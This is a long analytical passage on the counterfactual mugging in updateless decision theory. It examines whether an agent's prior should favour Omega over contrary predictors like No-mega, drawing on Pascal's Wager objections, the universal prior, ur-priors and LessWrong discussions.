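Defenders of Pascal have tried to break the tie by arguing that some gods are more probable than others. George Schlesinger proposed that when several bets have infinite expected value, we should choose the one we are most likely to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several reasons to think this favours Pascal's God. Jeff Jordan would dismiss some outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". James Franklin argues that Pascal was addressing worldly Parisians of 1660, who gave a grounded, non-zero probability only to Catholicism and atheism.

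Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, argues against the appeal to tradition. He later added that Pascal's contemporaries knew about Judaism, Islam, paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily see that people might hypothesise further religions. Even if we admit only established religions, Buddhism and many others remain. People who count only the god their own community attests will wager on different gods depending on where they were born. This may excuse each of them for ignoring the alternatives, but it gives an outsider no reason to prefer one god to another.

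Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, excludes "cooked-up" hypotheses and "philosophers' fictions" by appealing to the structure of the decision the Wager presents rather than to religious tradition. This is close to Nesov's stipulation, since both use the form of the problem to determine which possibilities count. An agent with a broad prior would still need a reason to think the world has that form.

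Paul Bartha's reply treats the Wager as a series of decisions and relies on neither tradition nor stipulation. After each round, a person adjusts the probability of each god in proportion to how good a bet it seemed in the round before. A set of probabilities is acceptable only if this process leaves it unchanged, and Bartha shows that some sets meet this condition. An updateless agent could run the process only before fixing its prior. It would also be judging a predictor more probable because betting on it seemed attractive, which is a doubtful way to find out which predictors exist.

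One participant in the June 2010 discussion adopted a simple version of the attested-only rule, planning to consider only kinds of godlike being that had actually appeared. None had so far. The participant admitted that this left them vulnerable to the first "godlike huckster" with an attractive exclusive offer. Another participant had already pointed out the deeper difficulty that Omega and No-mega both respond to what the agent intended before it had seen either of them.

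### Why testimony does not favour Omega

Tradition can serve as testimony that a god exists. Suppose exactly one of two gods, A and B, exists, both are equally probable at first, and the one that exists gives its followers a reward worth 100 units. People testify to A with probability 80 percent if A exists and 20 percent if B exists. Someone who hears the testimony and conditions on it raises the probability of A from 50 to 80 percent. The expected reward is then 80 units for following A and 20 for following B.

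An updateless agent keeps the probability of each god at 50 percent, but it can still act on the testimony. A policy of following A after hearing the testimony earns 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 units on average, while following B earns 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10. The agent therefore follows A, as does the person who conditions on the testimony.

The result changes if B behaves like No-mega and rewards anyone who *would* disregard testimony for A, even if they never hear it. A policy of disregarding the testimony then earns the reward in every world where B exists, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 units. Following A on hearing the testimony is still worth 40, so an updateless agent disregards the testimony, although a person who conditioned on it would follow A. Even if people always testified to A when A existed and never when B did, following A would be worth only 50 units, and the agent would be indifferent.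 Omega's appearance and its honest record are testimony of this kind, so they cannot make up for a prior that gives the contrary predictor too much weight.

An argument from simplicity does not depend on testimony. Scientists prefer the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, and in *You Bet Your Life* (1989), William Lycan and Schlesinger apply the same standard to conceptions of God. They argue that the simplest conception is an absolutely perfect being, because perfection implies all the other traditional attributes. Other conceptions leave questions open, and each answer would make them more complicated. Armour-Garb, in *Betting on God* (1999), argues that this strategy fails, though he thinks the many-gods problem can be solved another way. Saka also rejects the appeal to simplicity. But an updateless agent can at least use this kind of argument, because it can judge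 which predictors are simpler before it has seen any of them. To favour Omega, it would have to show that contrary predictors are more complex.

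## Choosing the prior before anything is observed

An agent with no idea which predictor is more likely might give Omega and the contrary predictor equal weight, and would then refuse to pay. Anyone who thinks the agent should pay must justify a prior that gives Omega slightly more than twice the contrary predictor's weight, without relying on having seen Omega. Philosophers and LessWrong writers have offered several accounts of what a prior is, but only some of them provide such a justification.

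### Equal weights

The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities when the agent has no reason to think one more likely than another. It seems to fit Omega and No-mega well, since they reward opposite answers and the agent has seen neither. An early commenter on Nesov's post said a superintelligence rewarding one kind of behaviour could exist "just as easily" as one rewarding the other. With equal weights and prizes of $10,000, refusing is better by $2,525, as in winwonce's table.

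But whether paying is better depends on how the agent counts the possibilities, even if it learns nothing new about predictors. Suppose it adds Yes-mega, which gives $10,000 to agents who would pay Omega. Each of the three predictors then has a weight of one third, and paying is better by $1,650. If the agent next splits No-mega into a version that explains the reward and a version that pays in silence, each of the four has a weight of one quarter, and refusing is better by $1,262.50.

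Wei Dai notes in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) that an agent can't give every possible world equal weight, even if it has observed nothing and so seems to have no reason to favour one over another. If there are infinitely many worlds, equal positive weights add up to more than 1, and weights of zero add up to 0.

Equal weights over a finite set of worlds cause a different problem. Suppose each world is a sequence of 1,000 coin tosses and every sequence has the same weight. Two sequences begin with 999 heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so betting on heads after 999 heads does no better on average than betting on tails. An agent with this prior can't profit from any pattern, whether or not it conditions on the tosses it has seen.

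Not knowing the ratio of the weights is also different from knowing that it is 1. A participant in the June 2010 discussion called the ratio a blind guess. Another LessWrong commenter, comparing Newcomb's problem with a reversed version, thought both were so improbable that their ratio was hard to approximate meaningfully. Someone who doesn't know the ratio has no better reason to choose 1, which makes the agent refuse, than 0.1, which makes it pay.

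In *Taking risks and picking posteriors*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2020) gives a more general rule for choosing a prior without evidence. He scores each candidate prior for accuracy in every possible world, sorts that prior's scores from best to worst, and takes a weighted sum. The weights reflect the person's attitude to risk, so a cautious person puts more weight on the worst case and a bold person puts more on the best.

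Pettigrew does not discuss predictors, but the rule is easy to apply to Caspian's magic box if we cover up the number written on it. An agent that puts at least half the weight on the worst case must give each predictor a probability of 50 percent, so it refuses to pay. An agent that puts 70 percent of the weight on the best case may give Omega 70 percent and No-mega 30 percent, or the reverse. It pays with the first prior and refuses with the second, and the rule permits both priors because it treats the two predictors alike.

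### Giving simpler worlds more weight

The universal prior can break this tie. It treats each possible world as the output of a computer program and gives a world less weight the longer its shortest program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a world whose shortest program has n bits gets a weight proportional to 2^−n. Unlike equal weights, this prior favours patterns. Printing 1,000 heads takes a shorter program than printing 999 heads and then a tail, so after 999 heads, another head is much more likely than a tail.

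The commenter who said that an agent would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers had this sort of prior in mind. The questioner accepted the answer, but was surprised that so many people say updateless agents pay without stating the assumption. The commenter gave no argument that muggers are in fact more likely, but interstice gave one in the discussion of winwonce's post.

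Suppose Omega and No-mega each take 1,000 bits to describe. No-mega could reason about the agent's behaviour in any number of worlds, so a complete description must also specify that it reasons about the world containing Omega. In interstice's example, this takes another 1,000 bits.

| World | Weight in the example | Does the answer to Omega affect the payoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | 999/1000 | No |
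| Omega exists | 2^−1000 | Yes |
| No-mega exists but reasons about something else | About 2^−1000 | No |
| No-mega exists and reasons about the answer to Omega | 2^−2000 | Yes |

The two relevant worlds differ in weight by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301, so the agent pays. One could object that No-mega is by definition a being that interferes with Omega's game, so nothing more is needed to direct its attention there. For that case, interstice suggested a penalty of several hundred bits for the interference itself, and later used 100 bits as an illustration.

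Any of these figures is far more than the argument needs. With equal prizes, the agent pays if the contrary predictor has less than 0.495 times Omega's weight. If d is the number of extra bits in the contrary predictor's description, this means that

2^−d < 0.495, so d > log₂(1/0.495) ≈ 1.01

One extra bit is therefore not quite enough to make paying the better policy, but two are. With two, paying is worth 4,950 × O and refusing 2,500 × O, where O is Omega's weight.

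### Whether the contrary predictor takes longer to describe

Under any prior, seeing Omega while No-mega watches is no more probable than seeing Omega, because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. The commenter in Nesov's thread who compared the two was right about this, but the comparison leaves out the worlds that contain only No-mega.

The argument from description length is meant to close this gap. Omega may be absent from No-mega's world, but No-mega's rule still refers to Omega's request, so a description of that world has to include the request. One participant replied to interstice that No-mega can predict the agent's answer without simulating the encounter, just as we can predict what many programs will do without running them. This doesn't remove the penalty, because No-mega's description has to specify which answer it is predicting, whatever method it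 uses.

But Omega's program has to contain much of the same material. When the coin lands heads, Omega predicts how the agent would respond to a request it never makes, and so does No-mega. Both programs need the text of the request and a method of predicting the answer. The figure of 2,000 bits is right only if the two descriptions have nothing in common, but a program can describe a predictor once and reuse it. If reversing the payment rule takes 20 bits, No-mega needs 1,020 bits and has about a millionth of Omega's weight, which is still small enough for the agent to pay. But No-mega doesn't have to toss a coin or collect $100. If leaving out those steps saves 25 bits and reversing the rule adds 20, No-mega needs only 995 bits and has 32 times Omega's weight.

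Honesty gives a better argument for a penalty. An honest Omega can follow one short instruction, to do whatever it says in its speech, which already covers the coin, the request and the prize. An honest No-mega can follow the same instruction, but its speech is longer because it has to describe Omega's offer and then add a rule of its own. At eight bits a character, 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of plain text, so a penalty of roughly that size is plausible. A silent No-mega needs no speech, but it still needs the text of Omega's request and a rule for whom to reward.

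Omega therefore probably has a shorter description than a contrary predictor defined in terms of Omega, though the difference may be tens of bits rather than a thousand. These figures are guesses, because nobody in the thread wrote out either program.

### General rules that never mention Omega

Some contrary predictors do not incur the penalty. For example, one could give $10,000 to anyone who would never hand money to a stranger. Its rule is short and does not mention Omega, but an agent that would pay Omega breaks it. If this predictor takes 990 bits to describe and Omega takes 1,000, it has 1,024 times Omega's weight. Refusing is then worth more than 10 million × O, compared with 4,950 × O for paying.

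An equally short rule might reward anyone who always gives money to a stranger who asks. This would not cancel the rule that rewards never giving. A sensible agent already refuses most strangers, because saying yes to all of them would be expensive in ordinary worlds, so it can't earn the reward for always giving, whatever it tells Omega. It can still earn the reward for never giving, but would lose it by paying Omega. Together, the two rules therefore count against paying, even if they are exactly the same length.

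Other short rules favour payers. For example, a predictor might reward anyone who would honour a bet they would gladly have accepted beforehand, and this rule also doesn't need to mention Omega. To know whether the universal prior favours paying overall, the agent would have to add up the contributions of all such rules. The argument about reference to Omega covers only some of the contrary predictors in that sum.

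### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the universal prior doesn't specify which language to use. Dai objects that a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet anyone could work out from this one which language its owner chose. He asks where that information came from.

The standard defence is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. A translator can convert programs in one general-purpose language into another, so the shortest program for a world can grow by at most the length of the translator. This limit is the same for every world, but it may be too large to keep Omega's weight above No-mega's. Suppose Omega takes 1,000 bits in one language and No-mega takes 1,100. With a translator of 60 bits in each direction, a second language could describe Omega in 1,060 bits and No-mega in 1,040. No-mega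 would then have about a million times Omega's weight. Practical translators are much longer than 60 bits and allow even larger reversals.

A language that produced this reversal would need something close to No-mega among its basic instructions. Most people would call that contrived, and anyone who wanted a language that also described many other worlds briefly would have good reason to avoid it. So the penalty is safest when it is large and holds in every language someone might ordinarily use. A penalty of two or three bits would be enough in the formula, but a harmless change of notation could remove it.

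*Probabilities are not the right concept*, a LessWrong post, recalls an example of Dai's in which trustworthy and benevolent aliens say they have a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this in every case, so a prior that contains only computable worlds gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero. The post doubts that an agent should be so certain. The same doubt applies to Omega if its predictions require more than a computer can do, because the universal prior would then give it no weight, however honest it seemed.

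### Larger promised rewards

A penalty in bits must also grow with the contrary predictor's reward. If that reward is R dollars, the agent pays only if the contrary predictor's description is more than log₂(R/4,950) bits longer than Omega's.

| Reward for refusers | Extra bits needed for paying to win |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.01 |
| $1 million | 7.66 |
| $1 billion | 17.62 |
| $10^30 | 87.38 |
| $10^100 | 319.92 |

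A penalty of 100 bits protects Omega against any single reward below about $6 × 10^33. That is far more money than exists, but a short program can specify a larger number. "10000" has five characters, and so does "9^9^9", which equals a number with about 370 million digits. A contrary predictor that promises this many dollars may therefore take no more bits to describe than one that promises $10,000, and no realistic penalty would outweigh the reward.

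Yes-mega can promise payers the same reward as No-mega, but its weight may not match. If only the shortest program counts, the weights are either equal or differ by at least a factor of two, since program lengths are whole numbers of bits. With a reward of this size, a one-bit difference between Yes-mega and No-mega would determine the result regardless of Omega. The universal prior therefore favours Omega dependably only if rewards also have a ceiling, which the prior does not itself supply.

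### Expectations formed by experience

Outside decision theory, people usually judge how likely something is from what they have met before. The early commenter on Nesov's post took this approach, saying that the best commitment depends on which type of being one expects to meet. The commenter expected to meet neither, but couldn't rule out fallible human analogues of both, and so declined to commit either way for now.

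Human analogues of Omega are easy to find, such as someone who lends money only to friends who would have lent to him if their positions were reversed. No-mega has human analogues too. An employer looking for a cashier may prefer applicants who would refuse to give cash to a stranger with a clever story. Suppose an agent has dealt with 30 people of these two kinds, of whom 24 rewarded willingness to pay and 6 rewarded refusal. If it expects predictors to follow the same pattern, it gives No-mega a quarter of Omega's weight, and it pays.

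Such a count can mislead, because people who ask for money are more noticeable than people who quietly judge how others would respond to being asked. If the agent notices 90 percent of the first kind and only 30 percent of the second, its 24 and 6 cases represent about 27 and 20 people. The ratio of the second kind to the first then rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and the agent should refuse. People's habits are also probably weak evidence about superhuman predictors, which might not share human reasons for rewarding anyone.

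Everyday expectation is based on earlier observations, even though it leaves out the present sighting of Omega, so it doesn't help an agent that has been updateless from the start.

Dai argues that the problem of choosing a starting prior remains even if evolution has built useful information into our genes. We can trust an inherited prior to the extent that evolution worked like a long process of conditioning on a great deal of evidence. That process must itself have started from a prior, which still has to represent total ignorance.

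### Starting beliefs that no evidence has touched

Philosophers call a starting point of this kind an ur-prior, or a hypothetical prior. Meacham (2016), in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, surveys proposals that use one in place of the beliefs a person actually held a moment ago. A person's degrees of belief at any time should equal the ur-prior conditional on all the evidence they have at that time:

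cr(A) = up(A | E)

Here A is any claim, E is the person's present evidence, up is the ur-prior and cr is the resulting degree of belief. The rule lets people correct past mistakes. If someone updated wrongly on Monday, ordinary conditioning on Tuesday's evidence may carry the mistake forward, while this rule starts again from the ur-prior. The rule also handles forgetting, since someone who learns that a fair coin landed heads and then forgets it returns to a probability of one half for heads.

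An updateless agent would keep the ur-prior and drop the conditioning. Whether it then pays Omega depends on what an ur-prior is, and Meacham distinguishes three readings.

On the first reading, the prior is the person's actual initial beliefs. This is simple, but some agents start out with evidence. Meacham's example is a robot that already has a fact in its memory when someone first switches it on. If that fact is a record of Omega's past dealings, the robot's initial beliefs already favour Omega, and it has no earlier beliefs to use instead. This reading also gives no prior for beings that have always existed, because they have no initial beliefs.

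On a functional reading, an ur-prior is any set of probabilities that, when conditioned on a person's evidence at any given time, produces their beliefs at that time. Several ur-priors may fit the same person equally well. For example, if someone has been certain of a fact their whole life, their ur-prior could have given it any probability above zero, since conditioning on their evidence would raise any such probability to 1.

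This flexibility is harmless for an agent that conditions, but it leaves an updateless agent without an answer. Suppose an agent has always known that Omega came out of the magic box. Both ur-priors below fit its beliefs, because each makes the agent certain of Omega once it conditions on this fact.

| | First ur-prior | Second ur-prior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Omega | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of No-mega | 0.2 | 0.8 |
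| Value of paying | $3,960 | $990 |
| Value of refusing | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Better policy | Pay | Refuse |

On the third reading, which Meacham finds most promising, an ur-prior expresses a person's evidential standards. These might be what the person finds plausible apart from any evidence, or what they think they ought to believe given each possible body of evidence. Such standards can change over time, so a person can revise them after thinking of a new theory, even without new evidence. Most people had never considered No-mega before reading about it, and they can then start giving it some weight. But Meacham's rule doesn't determine how the standards should change, and so leaves open how much weight No-mega should get.

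An ur-prior is the right kind of prior for an updateless agent because, by definition, it excludes the sighting of Omega. But that definition doesn't specify which probabilities the agent should assign. The agent will pay if it finds helpful predictors inherently more plausible, and refuse if it finds both kinds equally plausible.

Even a prior chosen without evidence can depend on what evidence might arrive later. Pettigrew tried applying his rule jointly to priors and plans for responding to evidence, much as an updateless agent evaluates whole policies. The permissible priors then varied with what the person might learn, and in one example with four possible states, two sets of possible evidence had no permissible prior in common. He concluded that it is better to choose the prior alone and then update by conditioning, which an updateless agent does not do.

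### The prior as a measure of care

A prior does not have to express belief. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* compares four accounts of what the weights on possible worlds might mean and finds something arbitrary in each.

| What exists | What the weights mean | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | How strongly the agent believes that each world is the real one | Which world is real seems arbitrary |
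| All possible worlds | How strongly the agent believes that it is in each world | There is no reason for unequal weights, but equal ones are impossible |
| All possible worlds, to different degrees | How real each world is | Which worlds are more real seems arbitrary |
| All possible worlds | How much the agent cares about each world | Which worlds to care about seems arbitrary |

Dai leans towards the last account because it leaves the most room for arbitrariness. People expect beliefs to fit the facts, but they may be allowed to have arbitrary values. He admits that this account could also be seen as adding another hard problem to the many that values already raise.

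Treating the weights as measures of care fits the updateless rule well. It seems odd for an agent to ignore evidence against its beliefs, but seeing Omega gives it no obvious reason to change what it cares about, just as learning that one lives in France is no reason to stop caring about people in Peru. The formula for choosing a policy permits this reading because it multiplies each weight by a payoff, and only the product matters. An agent that gives both predictors a probability of one half but cares a quarter as much about No-mega's worlds will behave like one that gives Omega four times the weight, so both will pay.

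Critics reply that an agent could then choose whatever prior it liked. One commenter on Dai's post asked whether a creationist and a rational atheist would differ only in taste, and why anyone should prefer simple worlds to worlds where everything turns out as they wish. Dai answered that thinking something does not make it so. He said that the right decision still depends in a lawful way on what the agent cares about, and that people do not care only about worlds where they get their way. He asked whether the commenter would put all their money into lottery tickets if given a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, he suggested, perhaps the commenter already cared more about simple worlds.

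The critic thought this was a good point, but replied that wishful thinking had failed in the past, which suggested that the world really was simple. An updateless agent can't choose its prior on these grounds, because those failures are observations. It could only say that it happens to care more about simple worlds.

Such an agent would weigh predictors much as the universal prior does, with the same advantages and difficulties. Another agent might care more about worlds where refusers prosper, and it would refuse. An agent that cared only about worlds where the coin landed tails would also refuse, but it would then be ignoring the same worlds that conditioning on tails rules out. *what does probability really mean* (2022), a LessWrong post written to find out whether the community had settled on an interpretation, says that many people seem to prefer the caring account, though the post's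 author has reservations about it. The account shows how an agent in the mugging could have stable weights that favour Omega, but it gives no grounds for saying that an agent with different weights is mistaken.

### Whether reason fixes the prior

Some philosophers think that an agent with different weights may have made a mistake. Rudolf Carnap, Timothy Williamson and Brian Hedden accept what Meacham calls Evidential Uniqueness, the view that each total body of evidence permits exactly one rational state of belief. If Uniqueness is true, an agent with no evidence has only one rational prior, so there is a correct ratio between the weights it gives Omega and the contrary predictor. But Meacham points out that defenders of Uniqueness still have to describe that prior in detail. Until they do, the agent can't use Uniqueness to work out the ratio.

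Reason might instead fix only part of the prior. The philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle says that beliefs should match known chances, so someone who knows only that a coin is fair should give heads a probability of one half. This settles how Omega's weight divides between heads and tails. It even settles the whole calculation in Caspian's magic box if the number on the box is visible, because p is then a known chance. Outside that example, no known chance process produces predictors, so the principle does not settle their relative weights.

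The opposite view appeared in a discussion below a later post by Dai, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. The discussion concerned another theory whose agents also need a prior, and Dai said he would find it "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior were subjective or arbitrary. A participant answered that the choice clearly is subjective, and that there is no uniquely correct prior, just as there is no uniquely correct programming language for Solomonoff's prior. Agents with a given prior tend to do well in universes that are likely under that prior, so no prior is best in every universe.

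The participant did think that reason could narrow the choice to a family of priors. Two priors belong to the same family if neither ever gives a possibility more than some fixed multiple (say, three times) of the weight the other gives it. Different reasonable ways of measuring the length of a description should then lead to similar results.

This is reassuring for an agent that conditions on evidence, since enough evidence will usually overwhelm a constant factor. In the mugging, however, that factor can determine whether the agent pays. Suppose one prior gives the contrary predictor a tenth of Omega's weight, so the agent pays. A second prior in the same family, differing from the first by a factor of at most three, could triple the contrary predictor's weight and cut Omega's to a third. This would raise the ratio to 0.9, and the agent would refuse. If the contrary predictor had a penalty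 of 100 bits, the constant would have to be about 800 trillion to change the decision. Similar priors therefore lead to the same decision only if the gap between the predictors' weights is large.

A few philosophers have suggested judging degrees of belief by how reliably they match the truth, whatever reasons the person can give for them. By this standard, a prior that favours Omega is better if beings like Omega are more common. An agent that has observed nothing cannot check whether they are.

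### Which accounts favour Omega

The table assumes that the contrary predictor's prize is the same as Omega's.

| Account | Rule | Verdict | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Give equal weight to possibilities the agent cannot tell apart | Refuse | The answer changes with how the agent counts the possibilities |
| Universal prior | Halve the weight for each extra bit of description | Pay, if the contrary predictor needs at least two more bits | The language is arbitrary, and short general rules or huge rewards can reverse the verdict |
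| Everyday expectation | Expect predictors to resemble people and things already met | Pay, if past experience favours those who reward payers | It relies on earlier observations, which may say little about predictors |
| Ur-prior | Start from beliefs or standards that no evidence has touched | Open | Several ur-priors can fit the same beliefs and give opposite verdicts |
| Measure of care | Weight each world by how much the agent cares about it | Depends on the agent's values | It gives no ground for criticising an agent with other values |
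| Evidential Uniqueness | Adopt the one prior that reason permits | Unknown | Its defenders still have to describe that prior |

The universal prior is the only account here whose rule can favour Omega without using any observation. Its preference is most secure when the contrary predictors refer to Omega and promise limited rewards. An agent relying on everyday expectation can favour Omega without using the present sighting, but only if it fixed its prior after gaining some experience of the world. An agent that cares more about simple worlds can also favour Omega before seeing it, but that preference is then part of its values. Indifference favours the contrary predictor, and the remaining accounts leave the choice open until someone supplies the weights.

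## What an observation changes when the probabilities stay fixed

If the prior doesn't settle whether to pay or refuse, the agent might consider that Omega has appeared and its rival hasn't. An updateless agent can't raise Omega's probability for this reason, but it can still respond to what it sees. A commenter in the thread *The counterfactual anti-mugging* pointed out that "updateless" does not mean acting the same way in all circumstances. As in the umbrella example, an updateless agent's best policy is often to do exactly what a conditioning agent would do.

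### Worlds that cancel

Suppose two policies, π₁ and π₂, give the same answer to every observation except one, which we can call o. To compare them, the agent subtracts one expected value from the other:

Σ_w P(w) × [U(w, π₁) − U(w, π₂)]

If a world's payoff doesn't depend on the policy's answer to o, the bracket is zero and the world cancels, however probable it is. Only the worlds that the answer influences remain, and these can include worlds where o never occurs.

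Suppose the answer influences only worlds where the agent observes o. A conditioning agent uses the same remaining terms but divides each by P(o), the total prior weight of those worlds. Dividing every term by the same positive number doesn't change which policy ranks highest, so the two agents choose the same action.

Wei Dai illustrates this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The agent's answer after a red first ball affects its score only in the half of the worlds where the first ball is red. Four of the nine remaining balls are red in those worlds, so the second ball is red in four ninths of them, and the best answer is 4/9, the same as for an agent that conditions. An agent that follows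 this policy to the end scores a total of −7.98 whatever the order of the colours, while one that always says 50 percent scores −10.

Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes this agreement as the normal case, with exceptions where a payoff depends on how the agent would respond to an input it never receives. In *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), the LessWrong user AlephNeil similarly says that in a game with several decisions, a player who forgets nothing can condition as usual and work backwards from the last decision, as long as only chance and the player's own moves determine what happens. This method can fail if the game contains "telepathic robots", machines that respond to the player's strategy whether or not the player has carried it out.

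The cancellation argument also works for part of what the agent has seen, so it provides a test for selective conditioning. The agent can take a fact as given without changing its choice if the fact holds in every world that the answer influences. If the fact is false in some of those worlds, taking it as given removes their terms from the sum and may reverse the choice.

### The red and green buttons

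When winwonce asked how seeing Omega could matter to an agent that never updates, interstice replied with an example. An agent will find a red button, a green button and a truthful sign. The agent's prior gives a 75 percent probability that the sign offers $5 for pressing the red button and a 25 percent probability that it offers $5 for pressing the green one.

| Policy | Payoff if the sign says red | Payoff if the sign says green | Expected value |
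|---|---|---|---|
| Always press red | $5 | $0 | $3.75 |
| Always press green | $0 | $5 | $1.25 |
| Press the colour on the sign | $5 | $5 | $5.00 |
| Press the other colour | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the sign says green. The agent still gives three times as much weight to the world with the red sign, and if it had to press the same button in both worlds, it would choose red. But the policies "always press red" and "press the colour on the sign" both earn $5 in the red-sign world, so that world doesn't affect the choice between them. In the green-sign world, following the sign earns $5 more, which adds $1.25 to the expected value, so the agent presses green.

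According to interstice, the agent *no longer* has any influence over the red-sign world once it sees the green sign. More accurately, its answer to the green sign never had any influence there. By looking at the sign, the agent learns which answer it now has to give, and that answer matters only in the green-sign world.

A small change to the red-sign world reverses the choice. Suppose a predictor in that world withholds the $5 from anyone who would have pressed green on seeing a green sign. Always pressing red still earns an average of $3.75, but following the sign now earns only $1.25. An updateless agent that sees the green sign should press red and get nothing, even though the sign is as clear and truthful as before.

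### Whether seeing Omega favours Omega

By analogy with the buttons, interstice argued that an agent that has seen Omega has far more influence over Omega than over the contrary predictor, even if the two are equally likely in the prior. In reply, winwonce pointed out that the agent's answer to Omega also affects the contrary predictor's world. Listing the possible worlds settles the disagreement.

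| World | Does the agent observe "Omega asks, tails"? | Does the payoff depend on the answer to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omega, tails | Yes | Yes |
| Omega, heads | No | Yes |
| Contrary predictor that rewards refusing Omega | No | Yes |
| Predictor that rewards refusing its own request | No | No |
| Neither predictor | No | No |

The last two worlds cancel out. The analogy therefore works for a predictor that rewards agents for refusing its own request, even if that predictor is much more probable than Omega. If its prior weight is 90 percent and Omega's is 10 percent, paying Omega still adds 0.1 × $4,950 = $495 to the agent's expected winnings.

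The analogy fails for the contrary predictor in winwonce's post, which rewards the agent according to what it would do if it met Omega. The contrary predictor's world has the same entries in the table as the world where Omega's coin lands heads. If the agent ignores the contrary predictor's world because it isn't in that world, it must ignore the heads world for the same reason, and then it has no reason to pay. In a later reply, interstice accepted that the agent influences a contrary predictor that reasons about its answer to Omega, but argued instead that such a predictor has much less weight, which makes the argument depend on the choice of prior again.

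In *SUDT*, Benja, another LessWrong user, gives a formal version of the updateless rule that shows why influence does not require observation. Benja notes that the model does not record which situations the agent actually experiences in a given world.

One of Benja's examples shows that even very strong evidence may not change the best policy. Omega, whose only role here is to run the game, tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. On heads, it asks a million people to name a side of the coin. On tails, it asks one of them at random. Humanity survives only if everyone who is asked names the side that came up.

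Anyone Omega asks should put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads, because Omega is certain to ask them if the coin landed heads and has a one-in-a-million chance of asking them if it landed tails. But if everyone acts on this belief and says heads, humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving. If everyone says tails, the chance is 999 in 1,000. These people all reason alike, so if one of them would say heads, the person Omega picks on tails would too. The best policy is therefore to say tails, even though the evidence supports believing that the coin landed heads.

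### Partial influence and partial concern

Influence can be a matter of degree. Soares and Fallenstein stress that an agent's choice can matter in this way even to a predictor that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the contrary predictor is right 75 percent of the time, so a refuser gets the $10,000 with probability 0.75 and a payer with probability 0.25. Refusing then gains $5,000 in its world instead of $10,000, and paying an accurate Omega is better as long as the contrary predictor's weight is below 0.99 times Omega's, twice the usual limit of 0.495. If the contrary predictor guesses at random, refusing gains nothing in its world, so that world doesn't affect which policy is better.

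Seeing Omega could therefore favour paying if it showed that Omega predicts the agent better than the contrary predictor does. The encounter gives no obvious reason to think so, even though Omega is standing in front of the agent. Omega's prize depends on the prediction it makes when the coin lands heads. It then has to work out how the agent would answer a request it never makes, and the contrary predictor has to work out the same thing.

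An observation might also change how much the agent cares about other worlds. One commenter on *SUDT* imagined someone who cares only about outcomes in the world they inhabit. Benja replied that a person's values are part of the decision problem, so under the theory this person should act on those values, which in the mugging means refusing to pay.

A participant in another LessWrong discussion asked about a compromise in which the agent cares less about worlds where it doesn't exist as a conscious observer, without ignoring them completely. We can apply the same idea to worlds without the present observation. Suppose the agent gives payoffs there a fraction k of their usual importance. The gain from paying is then

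k × (5,000 × O − 10,000 × C) − 50 × O

where O and C are the prior weights of Omega and the contrary predictor. If C is a quarter of O, the agent pays when k is above 0.02. If C is 0.49 times O, it pays only when k is above 0.5, and if C is half of O or more, it never pays. Caring less about unobserved worlds therefore makes paying less attractive, because it shrinks Omega's prize as much as the contrary predictor's but leaves the $100 cost unchanged.

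### Being inside a prediction

We can also understand the contrary predictor in terms of simulation. AlephNeil argues that if a predictor always does what the player would do in a certain state of information, we can treat the predictor's move as another move by the player in that state. On this view, the agent in the counterfactual mugging may hear "Omega asks, tails" both in the real meeting and in Omega's simulation of it.

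A contrary predictor adds a third place where the agent could see Omega. To decide whether to reward the agent, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do on meeting Omega. If it does this by simulation, the simulated agent sees Omega, hears that the coin landed tails and has to answer. So an agent that sees Omega can't rule out being a simulation in a world where Omega doesn't exist.

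Suppose the agent gives Omega and the contrary predictor equal prior weight, and hears the request exactly once in each possible world. The agent conditions on hearing the request and cares about the real agent's money.

| Where the agent may be | Credence | Gain from paying | Credence × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real meeting, tails | 25% | −$100 | −$25 |
| Omega's simulation, heads | 25% | $10,000 | $2,500 |
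| Contrary predictor's simulation | 50% | −$10,000 | −$5,000 |
| Total | | | −$2,525 |

Refusing is better by $2,525, as in the updateless calculation with equal weights. Seeing Omega doesn't change the odds between the two predictors, because the agent would have the same experience in either one's world. If this is right, even an agent that conditions on everything it sees gets no evidence for Omega from the meeting.

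The contrary predictor may not need to run a literal simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might treat a prediction as a copy of itself if the prediction is certain to match its behaviour. An agent that is sure it is not inside a prediction could still reject the credences in the table. But an updateless agent would refuse anyway, because its calculation uses the prior weights of worlds and does not depend on where the agent is.

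An agent that counts simulations of itself can accept a losing bet. One LessWrong participant described an Omega that asks for $101 on heads and pays $100 on tails if it predicts that the agent would have paid. If this Omega runs two simulations, an agent that counts them assigns a probability of two thirds to being simulated, and might pay because 2 × $100 is more than $101. It would then lose an average of 50 cents a game.

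The mistake is to credit each simulation with the whole prize. If each simulation controls half the prize, paying has an expected value of 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, a loss of about 33 cents, so the agent refuses. By the same reasoning, running a thousand simulations doesn't give a contrary predictor a thousand times as much influence.

### A record of repeated meetings

Meeting Omega many times doesn't necessarily change anything either. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers an Omega that repeatedly asks for $100, citing the same coin toss each time. Under the usual assumptions, an updateless agent keeps paying forever, because the choice between always paying and always refusing has the same structure as the choice in a single mugging.

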